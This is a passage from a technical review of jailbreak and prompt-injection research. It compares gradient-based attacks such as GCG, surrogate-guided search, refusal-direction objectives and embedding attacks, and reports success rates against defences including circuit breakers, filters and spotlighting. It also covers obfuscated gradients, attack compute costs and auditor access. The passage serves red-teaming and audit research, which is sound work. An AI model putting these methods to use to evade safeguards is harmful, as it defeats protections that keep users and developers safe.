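Ball and colleagues found that strings transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction, and that requests were easier to attack when they activated that direction less to begin with. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

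This suggests how a string could transfer between two models that have little else in common. If both have a refusal direction and a string pushes hard against it in one model, the string may also push hard enough in the other. Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2 1B, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than strings from Qwen did on Llama. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever model the strings come from. Angell and colleagues couldn't have seen such a difference when they compared similarity with transfer, because they averaged transfer in both directions for each pair of models.

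### What the target's scores add

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants the model to output one exact string instead of any compliant reply. Zou and colleagues say that attack strings optimised on Vicuna 7B nearly always made the larger Vicuna models comply. When Hayase and colleagues tried to elicit exact strings, pure transfer from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B never succeeded.

It failed in the other direction too, but there Hayase and colleagues also tried guided search.

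| Attack on Vicuna 7B | Surrogate | Exact strings produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pure transfer | Vicuna 13B | 0.0% |
| Guided search | Vicuna 13B | 38.8% |
| Guided search | Vicuna 7B itself | 79.1% |

With the same surrogate, access to the target's scores raised the success rate from zero to 38.8%. Using the target as its own surrogate, which requires its weights, about doubled that rate. The attacks on open models ran for up to 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step.

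Guided search can also use a surrogate that would be useless for pure transfer. To attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Hayase and colleagues used the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no safety training. It doesn't refuse requests, so an attacker can't use it to optimise a string to get past refusals, but it can still help to predict which text makes a given string more likely. The attack made GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce 86.0% of the target strings exactly, for at most 20 cents each. But it started from text that already repeated the target string, and that text alone produced 28% of them. Starting from random tokens, the attack succeeded on only two of 20 strings. OpenAI has since blocked the method the attack used to recover scores.

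### PAL, RAL and GCG on Llama 2

Sitawarin and colleagues report success rates on Llama 2 7B of 48% for PAL and 26% for RAL, its version with random swaps. They also give 56% for the original white-box GCG, but that figure comes from a different judge and a much larger budget, so the three figures are not a reliable measure of how much a surrogate recovers of what an attacker loses without the weights.

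| Attack | Loss tests on the target | Human judges | Exact target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, no fine-tuning | Up to 25,000 queries | 48% | 38% |
| RAL | Up to 25,000 queries | 26% | 10% |
| Original GCG | 256,000 | – | 56% |
| GCG++ | 256,000 | – | 80% |

The 48% for PAL and 26% for RAL come from two of the researchers reading the replies and counting a request as a success if the attack produced at least one clearly harmful reply at any step. For GCG, they counted only cases where the model produced the target text word for word. By that measure, PAL's rate falls to 38% and RAL's to 10%. PAL's lead over RAL is large either way, at 11 requests out of 50 by the first measure and 14 by the second, but it reflects the surrogate's starting string and filtering as well as its gradient.

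The original GCG also had a disadvantage that PAL and RAL didn't, because its usual target text leaves out the space token that Llama 2 strongly tends to put at the start of its replies. Sitawarin and colleagues raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76% just by adding the space. GCG++, which also changes the loss and avoids testing the same string twice, reached 80% after 500 steps and 94% after 1,000. The 56% figure therefore underestimates what an attacker with the weights can do.

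When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced GCG++'s gradient-based candidates with random ones, the attack still reached a 78% success rate on Llama 2 after 1,000 steps. That is about eight times RAL's rate on the same model, as scored by the same judge. But RAL had at most 25,000 queries, and scoring one string could take several, while the random version of GCG++ could test about 512,000 strings. Random proposals can therefore do well on Llama 2 if the attacker can test enough of them, and a surrogate helps most when the target allows only a few tests.

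## What testers and defenders lose without gradients

An attacker needs only one string that works, and can often find it without gradients by making enough queries. Testers and developers also use gradients for jobs that queries can't easily do. Developers have the weights of their own models, so the people who lack gradients are outside testers and companies that build on a model they can access only through its interface.

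### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while training it and teaches it to respond correctly to the attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write a version by Madry and colleagues as one search inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta} \; \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

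Here θ stands for the weights, δ for a change to the input x within a fixed limit, and ℓ for the loss on the correct answer y. The inner search looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Both use backward passes. If the inner search takes ten steps, each training example needs ten extra forward and backward passes. A full GCG run for every example would take far too much computation, so a language model's developer has to use an attack that needs much less.

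The clearest measurement comes from image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues attacked several defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, changing each pixel by at most 3.1% of its range. The adversarially trained model still classified 47% of the images correctly, while four other defences tested with the same limit classified between 0% and 9% correctly. They add that adversarial training is hard to scale to larger image collections and gives only limited protection against changes made under a different limit.

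Adversarial training has a similar limit in language models. Training R2D2 against GCG protected it from GCG but not from a handwritten template. Nasr and colleagues write that training gives meaningful robustness only when it optimises new attacks inside the training loop, and even then only against the kinds of attack it includes.

Leaving gradient attacks out of training can have the opposite effect. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 4B with a version that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. Each attack had up to ten steps per request.

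| Attack | Qwen3 4B | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Handwritten templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The training helped against PAIR, whose prompts are also ordinary language, but GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that GCG's strings differ from what the model saw in training. They didn't test this by training on such strings, which a developer could make with the model's own gradients.

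### Objectives inside the model

GCG's usual loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so anyone with full score access can compute it. A loss on activations or attention depends on internal values that a service normally doesn't expose. Without those values, a tester can't use that loss to compare candidate strings, however many queries the service allows.

Cakar and colleagues gave GCG a loss aimed at the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues used to study transfer. If h is the list of intermediate values at one layer and position, and d is the refusal direction, the loss is

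$$L = \left( \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} \right)^2$$

With d = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), the loss equals 9. A string that moves h to (1, 2) lowers it to 1. The rest of GCG stays the same. On Llama 2 7B, Cakar and colleagues found that averaging this loss over all layers and positions worked better than applying it only at the most influential place. They take this as evidence that the model spreads refusal across many layers.

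Whether such losses produce better jailbreaks is a separate question. Ben-Tov and Sharif changed a standard attack on Gemma 3 12B one part at a time, and two of the changes were internal objectives.

| Change to the attack | Median success compared with the standard attack |
|---|---|
| Added loss term that draws the model's attention to the string | Slightly lower |
| Loss that rewards a margin between logits | Slightly lower |
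| Added loss term for the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
| Target text taken from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search started from a handwritten jailbreak | More than twice as high, but very uneven |

Neither of the internal objectives consistently improved the results. The two largest improvements in the table came from a better target and a better starting string, and a tester with score access could use both. These results come from one model and one search method, and a different weight on the added terms might have changed them.

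Internal objectives are more clearly useful when the tester wants to study the internal values themselves, as Cardoso and colleagues did with Gemma 2 2B. A tester who can edit activations can also skip the search. Subtracting the refusal component from h = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). Cakar and colleagues report that earlier researchers matched or beat GCG's success rate with far less computation by removing this component at every layer. That shows how a model behaves with its refusal mechanism off, but it doesn't produce a prompt that turns the mechanism off.

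### Cheap worst-case tests

Every string of 20 tokens corresponds to a list of 20 embeddings, so the space of all such lists includes every string. The best soft prompt of that length must therefore have a loss at least as low as the best text. If a thorough search over embeddings found nothing, a tester would have good reason to think that no 20-token string would work either.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to attacks on any of a model's intermediate values. Some failures, such as a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger, are hard to find through inputs but may be easier to find inside the model. The paper cites several studies in which image models that were robust to internal attacks were also robust to ordinary ones.

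Embedding tests can take very little compute. Ciosek and colleagues' ten-step attack with exact gradients used only ten forward and ten backward passes per request for the search, and it succeeded on 72.1% of the requests that Qwen2.5 3B had refused.

The bound helps only when an embedding attack fails, and a failure is reassuring only if the optimiser was good and the search region was large enough. Ciosek and colleagues limited how far each embedding could move, so their search excluded most real strings, and a failure would have provided little evidence about them.

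### Why the gradient stops at the reply

Even with the weights, a tester can't run a backward pass from a finished reply to the prompt in the usual way, because the software uses the model's probabilities to choose discrete tokens. That choice isn't differentiable, and the chain rule needs every step to be.

Suppose the first word of the cooking assistant's reply will be either "Sorry", with a logit of 2.1, or "Sure", with a logit of 2.0. At temperature zero, the software picks "Sorry". If a small change to the prompt raises the logit for "Sure" by 0.05, the reply stays the same, so the slope of the judge's grade is zero. Raising it by 0.15 switches the first word, and perhaps the entire reply, in one jump. A gradient isn't useful for describing either case. At higher temperatures the software picks randomly, but it still picks a whole token.

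GCG avoids the problem by using a fixed target text, so the model never has to pick a token. But this relies on the assumption, stated by Cakar and colleagues, that the first few tokens determine the rest of the reply. Their own continuous attack gives the first target token five times the weight of each later one.

A reply that begins with the target text often doesn't go on to comply with the request. For example, the assistant can begin with the target text and then explain that it only discusses food. This is consistent with the drop in Tan and colleagues' success rates when GPT-4o judged the content of the replies. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the usual target a bottleneck.

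A tester can get a gradient for whole replies by averaging. Although one reply changes in jumps, the probability of each possible reply y to a prompt x changes smoothly. If R(y) is the judge's grade, the average grade has the gradient

$$\nabla_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The tester samples some replies, grades them, and weights the gradient of each reply's log-probability by its grade. The grades can come from a person or a program that has no gradient, which is why *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* builds its loss from sampled replies. The tester still needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient of the log-probability.

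The estimate is useful only if some of the sampled replies succeed. If 1% of the assistant's replies contain a poem and every other reply is graded zero, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no poem, which makes the estimated gradient zero. A fixed target text gives a usable gradient even when every reply is a refusal, which helps explain why attackers use fixed targets despite their weaknesses.

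Many deployed systems contain other parts that block a backward pass. A filter that searches for forbidden words has no gradient. A neural network filter has one, but it may split text into different tokens than the main model does, so its scores for token swaps won't correspond to the main model's. If a model sends an email and then reads the reply, no derivative passes through the mail server.

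### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can make gradients useless without making the model harder to fool. For example, suppose an attacker wants to lower the loss (x − 1)², and a defence rounds x to the nearest 0.1 before the model receives it. At x = 0.42, the model receives 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. A tiny change in x doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. Gradient descent would never move x from this starting point, and a tester using it might report that the model is robust.

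Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real defence on the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence g changes its input only slightly, the approximation can be to leave the input alone:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z) \quad \text{at } z = g(x)$$

where f is the model's loss. In the example this gives 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. A step of size 0.1 moves x to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.25. PEZ treats its projection to the nearest tokens in the same way.

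Rounding is one of three causes of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Another is randomness in the defence, which makes the gradient from a single run unreliable, but the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The third is a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control during backpropagation. The attacker can avoid the long calculation by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

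Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two used adversarial training. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

They also list signs that a test has met a useless gradient instead of a robust model:

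- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes to the input doesn't raise the success rate, or unlimited changes don't bring it to 100%.

One published result on language models shows the second sign. Against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, GCG never succeeded, while the text-only attack IHO usually did. This sign is harder to interpret for text because the attacks don't search the same inputs. In the image tests, every attack had the same limit on pixel changes, but GCG changes only a short string after the request, while IHO rewrites the whole prompt. Running GCG and RAL on the same 20 tokens would be a cleaner test. If random proposals clearly beat gradient proposals there, the gradient would be the likely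 cause of GCG's failure.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences using four kinds of attack: gradients (GCG), reinforcement learning, search by a language model, and people. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated office where a model handles messages, calendars and travel bookings.

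| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | About 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Same | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on existing attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
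| StruQ | Training on existing attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on existing attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
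| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares actions | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, after testing on fixed lists of attacks or with general methods that weren't adapted to the defence. A fixed list can miss a lot. On GPT-5 Mini without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

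The comparison provides little evidence about gradients, because Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. For each defence they chose the attack they expected to work best, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text because they still find gradient attacks unreliable.

Some attacks that didn't use gradients still used internal information. Against RPO and circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack's reward depended partly on the probability of a chosen target text, which requires score access. The search attack used a second language model to grade each attempt from 1 to 10, and against the filters it also received their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues found that knowing only whether an attempt succeeded gave the search too little information.

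People did best as a group. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios used in both the competition and the search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But many people could try each scenario, and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it several times might have helped more than running it longer.

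The study also left out defences that set the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, attacks on such a system can't succeed because the planted text has no influence on which actions it takes. Nasr and colleagues note that these designs suit only some tasks and make the system less useful. The filters also made the system less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the Protect AI filter cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

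### Does a white-box test cover black-box attackers?

Someone with the weights can always ignore them and run a black-box attack. The strongest possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the strongest black-box one, if both are allowed the same inputs, number of tries and judge. If testers could find the strongest white-box attack and it failed, they would know that every black-box attack under the same conditions would fail too.

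In practice, testers run a particular attack, and other attacks may succeed more often. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' ten-step test on Qwen3 4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests, while PAIR, which uses only text, succeeded on 98%. A developer who ran only GCG would have badly underestimated the risk from ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues note that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. A tester with the weights should therefore also run the best text-only attacks and have people try to break the defence.

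White-box tests can overestimate the risk too. An embedding attack uses inputs that no chatbot user can send. A test on the bare model also leaves out any filters the company places around it, which may stop attacks that the model alone would not.

### How much computation an attack takes

Two attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of work. Computer security has long measured a system's strength by the effort needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting floating-point operations. They estimate the cost of a forward pass as

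$$C \approx 2NL$$

where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens. They count a backward pass as twice that. For each attack they report the average computation per request at which half the requests have succeeded. They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight handwritten templates on 200 requests, with ten random seeds. The table gives this cost in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

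| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |

GCG takes 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the templates take only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist compute-heavy gradient attacks much better but gain little protection from attacks that need little compute.

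Part of the difference arises because GCG runs more than a hundred forward passes through the target at every step, so the compute it uses would rise steeply with model size even if it needed no more steps. A template attempt needs one reply from the target and one verdict from a judge model with 8 billion weights, and the judge uses about the same compute whatever the target's size. The success rates are more direct evidence that the larger models were harder to attack with GCG, since its rate fell by 26 percentage points and the templates' rate by only five.

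GCG's search was also very short. Ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280 tests, or 0.5% of the usual 256,000. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, one step on the 7B model takes roughly 200 trillion operations for a prompt of about 100 tokens, so the 399.7 trillion in the table correspond to an average of about two steps. Two steps can replace at most two of the 20 exclamation marks GCG starts with. Many of those successes probably resulted more from the model's tendency to answer, or from a lenient judge, than from the gradient.

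The figures are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging GCG at full strength. On the 7B model, reaching a 50% success rate took about 18 times as much computation with GCG as with templates. An attacker who wants to save computation would choose templates, even with access to the weights. A developer who wants attacks to require more computation therefore has to consider the working attack that requires the least. Some training choices lowered that requirement. On Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after fine-tuning on example replies and on 90% after two further stages.

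Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried moving the compute-heavy part to a surrogate. Strings from a smaller model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and more steps on the surrogate hardly raised the rate. (The surrogate is listed as Qwen2.5 0.5B in the paper's results but as Tulu 3 8B in its set-up.) The researchers did not adapt any of the attacks to a particular defence or test any commercial model.

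### What auditors can see

Outside auditors usually depend on the developer for access. Casper and colleagues describe which tests each level of access allows. They call access "de facto white-box" when the auditor can run any calculation on the model but can't copy its weights.

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Fixed test sets, handwritten attacks, transferred attacks, gradient-free search |
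| Queries and probabilities | All of these, and searches guided by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | All of these, and gradient attacks, attacks on intermediate values, study of the model's internals, fine-tuning |
| Information about development | Checks of training data, code, methods and the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues argue that audits needing high assurance should have at least de facto white-box access and information about development. One of their reasons is that gradient attacks are stronger and more efficient. The evidence for this is good for image models but weaker for language models, where they grant that some black-box attacks are competitive and that people wrote some of the best ones. They cite transferred gradient attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as among the most effective, but those hardly ever worked on Claude 2, and RAL later did about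 as well as GCG without using a gradient.

Their other reasons don't depend on which attack works best. Fine-tuning a model on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed, and no number of queries can substitute for fine-tuning. Studying the model's internals can give evidence that a problem is absent, while queries can only find examples of it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could detect the user's politics from the model's intermediate values, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of even-handed replies.

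Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because queries test the actual system, work regardless of its internals, and give results that match its behavior in practice. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who ask for more than that minimum when the stakes are high. Google went further in 2021, when it told the European Union during work on the AI Act that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

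Developers' main objection is that wider access could leak the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates white-box access as both the most accurate basis for evaluation and the greatest security risk, since activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

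- The auditor sends calculations to an interface and the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor first writes the tests on a mock model, and the developer then runs them on the real one.
- The auditor works at the developer's premises on secured computers. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.
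- Contracts and law bind the auditor to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

Each has drawbacks. On-site work requires travel and secure rooms. An interface flexible enough for serious research is hard to build. Casper and colleagues call its design an open problem because a harmless-looking combination of outputs may reveal the weights. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They also expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires otherwise.

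Outside evaluators' access to models is still uneven in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access to give and often allow only queries through an interface. Its examples of deeper access before release are the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, and pilot projects by the non-profits METR and Apollo Research.

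Pressure for more has grown since. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title includes independent evaluation. It also cites a September announcement of a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded evaluation", and an October Reuters report on a fight over how much of such reviews the public will see.
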